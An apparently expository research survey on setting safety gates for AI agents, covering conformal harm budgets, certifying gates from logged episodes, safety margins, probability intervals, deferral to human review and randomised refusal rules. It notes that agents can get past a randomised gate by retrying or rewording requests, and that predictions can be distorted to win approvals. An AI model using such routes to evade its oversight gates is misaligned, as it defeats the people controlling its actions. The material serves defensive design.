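The formula for the harm budget limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, although Feng and colleagues describe it as a share of those the agent carries out by itself. With a 1% budget, if the system carries out only a tenth of the proposals, up to 10% of those could be harmful on average. If only 0.5% of proposals are harmful, carrying out every proposal meets the budget. A 1% harm budget is therefore very different from a 1% threshold for each action.

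On 150 harmful tasks, CORA's decisions about when to intervene were correct for 80% of them, compared with 44% for AutoGLM, an agent with no added safeguard. But CORA's harm rate was slightly higher, at 4.4% compared with 3.6%. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover these tasks, because Feng and colleagues wrote them independently and kept them separate from the data used to set the cutoff. On another benchmark, CORA caught 76% of unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of safe ones.

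#### Approving a gate before using it

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, used exact bounds to decide whether to approve a new gate for an agent that runs computer commands. They decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could be 95% confident that harm occurred in at most 25% of episodes and, separately, 95% confident that the agent succeeded in at least 37%.

Researchers tested two gates that refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. Their logs covered 7,200 episodes without a gate, so they had no record of how the agent would respond to a refusal. To find out, they restarted the agent from saved states at the points where each gate would first have intervened.

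| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm rate from logs alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Estimate after restarting the agent | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Decline | Approve |

Treating each refusal as the end of the episode would have given gate 1 a harm rate of 24.45%, and the gate would have passed under the rule.

More detailed records can also reduce the margin a designer needs. For a gate that ends the episode when it intervenes, 300 logged episodes were enough to certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% if the log recorded harm at each step. Without that detail, the lowest limit that could be certified was 15.9%, because the log didn't show whether harm happened before or after the gate would have stopped the agent.

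### How a tested cutoff can fail

A cutoff can fail when the actions change. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) proves that the expected loss after a change is at most the original budget plus the total variation distance between the old and new cases, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If the budget is 1% and a new kind of action replaces 5% of the traffic, the guaranteed limit rises to 6%.

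Even a modest update to an agent can make old data unreliable for predicting its behavior. When Zhao and colleagues gave their agent a new model, it reproduced none of 99 logged episodes. Telling an agent about the gate also made it abandon tasks more often than expected from the old logs.

Feng and colleagues propose giving more weight to labelled actions from apps that have become more common. This can correct for a change in the mix of apps, but not for actions within an app becoming more dangerous. Even when traffic doesn't change, a limit on the overall harm rate can hide a dangerous group of actions. A group that makes up 5% of actions could have a harm rate 20 times the limit without the overall rate exceeding it. Setting a separate cutoff for each group avoids this, but requires enough labelled actions in every group.

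All these methods are less precise when harms are rare. A cutoff that depends on 9 observed harms has a random error of about a third. To support a threshold near one in a million, even a record with no harms would need to contain millions of actions. If the labels contain no harms of a particular kind, the cutoff may offer no protection against that kind.

The optimizer's curse also applies when a designer tests many cutoffs on the same data. To keep the overall error rate at 5% across 20 cutoffs, a designer can test each at 0.25%. Showing a harm rate below 1% then takes 597 harmless actions instead of 299. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses a correction of this kind and abstains if no cutoff passes. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) starts with the strictest cutoff and relaxes it step by step until a test fails, a procedure that needs no correction.

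Neither method protects a designer who sees the result, adjusts the predictor and tests it again on the same labels, so the final test needs new data.

### Safety margins in regulation

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary for developers. Under its Safety and Security chapter, published on 10 July 2025, those who sign should include a safety margin when deciding whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The margin should suit the risk and allow for uncertainty about the risk's sources, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, a model's abilities may improve after the assessment, testers may miss some of what it can do, and users may get around the safeguards.

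The Code doesn't give a numerical margin, so two developers could use very different margins and both say they had followed it. It also applies to a model as a whole, and its risk levels are based mainly on what the model can do, so there may be no probability from which to subtract δ.

### Objections to safety margins

One objection is that a margin can hide a value judgement. A cutoff of 0.005 at the gate could mean that the designer considers one allowed harm as bad as 199 needless refusals, or only as bad as 99 but worries that the predictor understates risks by half. A more accurate predictor would justify raising the cutoff only in the second case.

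Margins can also build up without anyone choosing the total. Suppose a legal team halves the 1% threshold, the engineers halve it again, and the predictor's developer has already doubled every prediction to be safe. The gate then refuses actions with a real risk above 0.125%, as if one harm were as bad as 799 needless refusals. Reporting t and δ separately, with the evidence for δ, would make this easier to notice.

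A margin can also be too permissive. Zhao and colleagues warn that an organisation could choose a margin or a definition of loss that favours approval. They recommend declaring both before seeing the results.

Another objection is that margins make refusal the default, even when refusal is dangerous. Suppose restarting a failing server has a 1.2% chance of causing a serious outage, and leaving it alone has a 0.8% chance. If an outage causes a loss of 99 units and blocking an agent from restarting the server causes a loss of 1, refusing has an expected loss of 1 + 0.792 = 1.792 units, compared with 1.188 for allowing the restart. A gate that ignores the 0.8% risk would compare 1.188 with 1 and refuse, and a larger margin would make it refuse more actions like this.

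The designer should compare the predicted risk of refusing with the predicted risk of not refusing. An error in either prediction can make refusal look safer or more dangerous than it is, so neither raising nor lowering the cutoff is cautious in every case.

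## Using probability intervals and gradual decision rules

A safety margin moves the cutoff but leaves it sharp, so a tiny distortion can still reverse a decision when the prediction is near the new cutoff. A designer could instead use a range of probabilities for each action, or make the gate respond gradually as the prediction rises.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley represented a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For a yes/no event, the set is usually an interval. If the evidence about an action supports any p between 0.006 and 0.014, the expected loss is between 0.986 and 0.994 units for refusing the action and between 0.594 and 1.386 units for allowing it.

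Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for such cases, including these:

- **Maximin** picks the action whose worst expected result is best. The highest expected cost is 0.994 for refusing and 1.386 for allowing, so the gate refuses.
- **E-admissibility** keeps every action that is best for at least one probability in the set. Allowing is best below 0.01 and refusing is best above it, so both remain.
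- **Interval dominance** removes an action only if its lowest expected cost is above another action's highest. The two cost ranges overlap, so both remain.

With two actions and the gate's costs, maximin refuses when

(1 − t) × upper end + t × lower end > t.

At a threshold of 1%, maximin gives the upper end of the interval 99% of the weight, so it works much like a safety margin that grows with the interval's width. At a threshold of 50%, it uses the midpoint.

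E-admissibility and interval dominance always agree at this gate, because a higher p raises the expected loss from allowing an action and lowers the expected loss from refusing it. Both rules allow an action if its whole interval is below t, refuse it if the whole interval is above t, and otherwise leave the choice open. They can disagree when there are more than two options. In an example from Troffaes, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and a gambler can choose one of six bets. Interval dominance keeps five bets and E-admissibility keeps three. Maximin picks a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. That bet isn't E-admissible, because at every probability in the range some other bet pays more on average.

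Maximin selects an action even when nobody knows anything about p. With an interval from 0 to 1, the gate would refuse, because the worst-case loss is 1 for refusing and 99 for allowing. The other two rules leave both actions open until evidence narrows the interval enough.

### Objections to intervals

New evidence can make an interval wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose an action has a p of exactly 0.008, and a monitoring tool flags half of all harmless actions. It also flags between 25% and 75% of harmful actions, but nobody knows the exact rate. Whether or not the tool flags the action, p could then be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.012. A maximin gate would therefore allow the action before checking the tool and refuse it afterwards.

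The usual reply, also made in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is that the two ends of an interval leave out information. Bayes' rule updates each probability in the set separately. If the tool flags 75% of harmful actions, p is 0.012 after a flag and 0.004 without one. If it flags 25%, these numbers swap. No assumption about the tool makes the action riskier after both results. A designer who compares complete policies in advance would allow the action regardless of the flag, because the expected loss is 0.792 units under every assumption, compared with 0.992 for always refusing. Bradley also defends sets of probabilities against this objection in a thesis on decisions under scientific uncertainty.

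Another objection is that probability intervals can lead to inconsistent choices over time. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues from a sequence of bets that a perfectly rational person's probabilities must be single numbers. A similar problem could arise at the gate. Suppose its owner can pay 1 unit for insurance that pays 100 if the action does harm, and can then sell the same cover to someone else for 1.1 units. Doing both earns 0.1 units for certain. With p between 0.006 and 0.014, buying is worth between −0.4 and 0.4 units on average, and selling is worth between −0.3 and 0.5. An owner who follows maximin and considers each deal alone rejects both, and E-admissibility also permits rejecting both. Someone with a single value of p would accept at least one, because buying is profitable on average when p is above 0.01 and selling is when p is below 0.011.

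The owner can avoid this by planning the two decisions together, since accepting both deals beats rejecting both at every p. Elga objects that someone who cares only about total winnings shouldn't let an earlier bet affect whether they take a later one. Chandler replies that at least one version of the interval model satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle, and that Elga gives no good reason to insist on the stronger form. In practice, a gate should evaluate related actions together where possible. Maximin seems especially weak when decisions come in sequence. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) notes that Seidenfeld preferred E-admissibility for such problems.

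Acting on the midpoint of the interval doesn't solve the problem either. Elga originally wrote that people who do this bet as if they had precise probabilities, but later published a correction crediting Moss with a counterexample. That claim fails because midpoints don't always add up. Suppose an action might leak data or delete it, but not both, and we know only that the total probability of harm is at most 0.02. The midpoint is 0.01 for each kind of harm and also 0.01 for the total, but if each kind of harm had a precise probability of 0.01, the total would be 0.02.

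Someone also has to choose the interval. With maximin, lowering the upper end from 0.014 to 0.0099 is enough to turn a refusal into an approval, so a developer who wants more approvals has a reason to report narrow intervals. Defenders of intervals can reply that a single probability also depends on choices, such as the prior, and that an interval shows some of this uncertainty. A designer can limit the developer's discretion by fixing a procedure in advance, such as using the range of predictions from 200 bootstrap refits. The designer should then check that, over a large group of actions, the frequency of harm falls between the average lower and upper ends of the intervals. This check matters because models that share an error can produce a narrow interval that excludes p.

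### Deferring to a human or a further test

When a rule leaves both actions open, the gate can pass the decision to a human reviewer or run a further test. Suppose this costs c and always leads to the right decision. Deferring is cheaper than allowing when p is above c/b, and cheaper than refusing when p is below 1 − c/a. Some values of p satisfy both conditions only if

c < ab/(a + b).

At the gate, this limit is 0.99 units, which is the expected cost of either action at the threshold.

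| Cost of review, c | Range of p for which the gate should defer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0051 to 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.0091 to 0.1 |
| 0.98 | 0.0099 to 0.02 |
| 0.99 or more | None |

The ranges extend much further above the threshold than below it because most actions the gate refuses are harmless. At p = 0.1, refusing an action has an expected loss of 0.9 units, compared with 0.5 units for sending it to review.

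Chow published the best-known version of this rule in 1970. If either mistake costs 1 and deferring costs c, the rule is to defer when p is between c and 1 − c (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that c must then be below 0.5, because random guessing has an average cost of 0.5. The cost of deferring can also vary between cases, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For a gate, a small payment might take a minute to review and a change to a program an hour.

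Reviewers can also miss harmful cases. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas that can account for this by assigning a larger loss to deferring a harmful case than a harmless one. If the reviewer at the gate misses 10% of harmful actions and c is 0.5, the upper end of the range falls from 0.5 to 0.046, while the lower end rises only slightly, to 0.0056.

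The width of an interval is a poor guide to whether a review is worthwhile. Even when p is exactly 0.3, a review that reveals whether the action is harmful is worth up to 0.7 units. For the action with p between 0.006 and 0.014, a review that costs 2 units is never worthwhile, however uncertain p is.

Maximin can also choose a review when choosing randomly between refusing and allowing would have a lower expected loss. If c is 0.992, maximin defers the action with the interval from 0.006 to 0.014, because refusing could have an expected loss of 0.994. But refusing with 99% probability and allowing with 1% probability has an expected loss of 0.99 at every p, which is less than the review's 0.992. Troffaes makes the same argument about the bet that always pays 2.35. Choosing randomly between two of the other bets, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever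 way the coin lands.

Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when the probabilities are inexact estimates. They prefer to choose the cutoffs from data on how many harmful and harmless cases fall on each side. They also distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones. A predictor may give a very low q to an action unlike anything in its training data, so a gate needs a separate check for unfamiliar actions.

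Deferral replaces one sharp cutoff with two. When c is 0.9, a tiny distortion can still move an action from review to approval if its p is just above 0.0091.

### Making refusal gradually more likely

A gradual rule removes the sharp cutoff by making refusal more likely as q rises. In its linear form, the gate always allows actions with q below t − w/2 and always refuses those with q above t + w/2. In between, it refuses with probability

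r = 1/2 + (q − t)/w.

To apply the rule, the gate draws a random number between 0 and 1 and refuses if the number is below r. We can limit the effect of a distortion in three steps:

1. The refusal probability has a slope of at most 1/w, so a distortion of q − p changes it by at most |q − p|/w.
2. If the gate uses the same random number in both cases, its decision based on q differs from its decision based on p only if the number falls between the two refusal probabilities. The chance of this is at most |q − p|/w.
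3. If the average size of the distortion is ε, the expected share of decisions that change is therefore at most ε/w.

In the running example, a band of width w = 0.01 covers actions with q between 0.005 and 0.015. With a distortion budget of 0.00004, at most 40 of the day's 10,000 decisions change on average, compared with 200 under a sharp cutoff. Tightening the budget also helps more with the band. A budget 100 times smaller lowers the limit to 0.4 decisions a day, compared with 20 under a sharp cutoff. With that smaller budget, a contractor who earns 5 units per allowed action would gain at most 2 units a day instead of 100.

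The drawback is that the gate sometimes makes the wrong decision even when the predictions are exact. Expected regret is the probability of an error times the size of the loss, as *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) explains. If p is a distance d from the threshold and inside the band, the expected regret is

(a + b) × d × (1/2 − d/w).

This regret is largest when d = w/4, where it equals (a + b) × w/16, or 0.0625 units at the gate. Its average over an evenly filled band is (a + b) × w/24, which adds up to about 21 units a day for the 500 actions in the band. The gradual rule also lets through about one additional harm every five days. Halving the width of the band would reduce the regret to about 5 units a day but raise the limit on changed decisions to 80.

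Whether a gradual rule is worthwhile depends on how likely a targeted distortion is. Under a sharp cutoff, the distortion that flips 200 decisions causes 40 units of regret a day. The linear rule causes 21 units even without distortion, and the same distortion raises that to about 32. The saving is therefore modest, and a designer with good evidence that the predictor isn't distorted should keep the sharp cutoff. The stronger reason to use a gradual rule is to reduce other people's influence over the decisions.

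#### How an interval leads to the linear rule

The linear rule is also the best response to an interval for someone who wants to minimise the largest possible expected regret. Suppose p could be anywhere within δ of q, and this interval includes t. If the gate refuses with probability r, the expected regret is

- (a + b) × r × (t − q + δ) if p is at the bottom of the interval, and
- (a + b) × (1 − r) × (q + δ − t) if p is at the top.

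The larger of these two is minimized when they are equal, which gives r = 1/2 + (q − t)/(2δ). This is the linear rule with w = 2δ. For the action with p between 0.006 and 0.014, the gate would refuse half the time, and its largest expected regret would be 0.2 units, compared with 0.4 for always refusing or always allowing.

Dominitz and Manski judge rules by maximum regret in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*. They point out that a plug-in rule can't split identical cases like this, except at a tie. They also found that random error from a limited sample sometimes lowers maximum regret when the prediction model or the threshold is wrong. The gate is an example of how randomness can help. If it predicts 0.009 for every action when p = 0.012, a sharp cutoff is always wrong and has a regret of 0.2 units per action. The linear rule refuses 40% of these actions,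 which lowers the average regret to 0.12. If the gate correctly predicted 0.012, the randomness would raise the regret from 0 to 0.06.

### The limits of a gradual rule

A gradual rule doesn't protect against a shift that affects every prediction equally. If every prediction is 0.00004 too low, the decision changes on 2 actions a day under the sharp cutoff. Under the linear rule, the shift affects all 500 actions in the band, but each decision has only a 0.4% chance of changing, so the expected number of changed decisions is still 2 a day.

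A limit on average distortion doesn't prevent large individual errors. A limit of 0.00004 averaged over 10,000 actions allows a total distortion of 0.4. Someone could use nearly all of that total to make one action with p = 0.39 look safe, which would cause 38 units of regret.

Randomising also lets an agent succeed by trying again. The linear rule has a 70% chance of refusing an action with p = 0.012. If the gate makes a new random draw for each attempt, the agent has an 83% chance of getting the action through in five attempts, even when every prediction is exact. An agent that can try indefinitely will eventually get any action with p below 0.015 past the gate.

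The gate can prevent this by fixing the draw for each action. For example, it could compute the random number from a secret key and a description of what the action would do. The description must stay the same when the agent rewords its request, or each new wording would get a new draw. If that is too difficult, the designer can put the whole band below the threshold, which combines a gradual rule with a safety margin. A band from 0.005 to 0.01 also adds about 21 units of regret a day when predictions are exact, but it never allows an action with p above 0.01. Its limit on changed decisions is 80 instead of 40.

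Some gradual rules have no probability above which they always refuse. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) uses a smoothed rule that economists call quantal response. In its usual form, the log-odds of refusing are proportional to the difference in expected loss between allowing and refusing. If this rule were as steep as the linear one at the gate's threshold, it would still allow 1.8% of actions with p = 0.02. An agent with unlimited new draws could eventually get any action through.

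### Smooth calibration and added noise

A low smooth calibration error gives a guarantee for a gradual rule but not for a sharp cutoff. Gopalan and Hu note that making the allowed weights up to L times steeper multiplies the measured error by at most L. The linear rule has a slope of 100 at the gate, so the expected frequency of refused harmful actions differs from the predicted frequency by at most 100 times the smooth calibration error.

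In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, shifting the predictions by one millionth raised the regret from 100 to 200 units. With the linear rule, the regret stays at 100 units after the same shift, because the rule rejects almost exactly half of the safer actions and half of the riskier ones.

Adding random noise to q before applying a sharp cutoff has the same effect as a gradual rule. With evenly distributed noise between −w/2 and w/2, it is exactly the linear rule. In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang work out how much noise to add. They start with the distance to calibration, ε, which is the smallest average change that would make the predictions calibrated. The amount of noise has two opposing effects:

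- Noise of typical size s makes decisions worse even when the predictor is calibrated. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most about 2s.
- Noise also makes nearby predictions lead to similar decisions. If two predictions differ by ε, the remaining difference in their effects is roughly proportional to ε/s.

The total is smallest when s is about √ε, which gives a loss of order √ε for any decision with bounded payoffs. This loss is relative to the best result from any calibrated predictor within ε of the original. There is also a proof that no method of adjusting the predictions without seeing the outcomes can guarantee a loss below √ε/2.

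The guarantee is too weak for the gate. For ε = 0.00004, the formula for Laplace noise, a common kind, gives a maximum loss of about 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 99 gives 5.3 units per action, several times the loss from refusing everything. The actual loss could be far smaller, because the formula has to cover every possible task and distribution, including one in which all the cases are at the threshold. When cases are spread evenly near the threshold, the linear rule loses only 0.002 units per action.

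Noise may also be unnecessary when a predictor's miscalibration changes gradually with q. Hartline, Wu and Yang cite an earlier result that the expected calibration error of such predictors is already of order √ε without noise. Where possible, training directly for good decisions is better than adding noise later. When a forecaster learns from outcomes over a million rounds, the best known method for limiting calibration decision loss achieves a loss of about 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding noise to forecasts trained only for a small distance to calibration can't guarantee a loss below about 0.01.

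Gradual decisions have another advantage when someone can see the forecast and then control the event. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) considers an opponent who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so ordinary calibration is impossible. But a forecaster who alternates between 50.01% and 49.99% is smoothly calibrated, because it rains on half the days and every forecast is close to 50%. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would be wrong every day, while someone who uses a gradual rule would be right about half the time.

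Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can guarantee smooth calibration against any such opponent with a method that uses no randomness and only a limited record of recent forecasts and outcomes. The gate would have trouble using this method because it doesn't observe what refused actions would have done. A gradual rule provides some of the missing data because it allows a known share of actions throughout the band. If the gate had a 30% chance of allowing an action and allowed it, an evaluator can count the outcome 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times when estimating how often actions cause harm. This doesn't work above the band, where the gate refuses every action.
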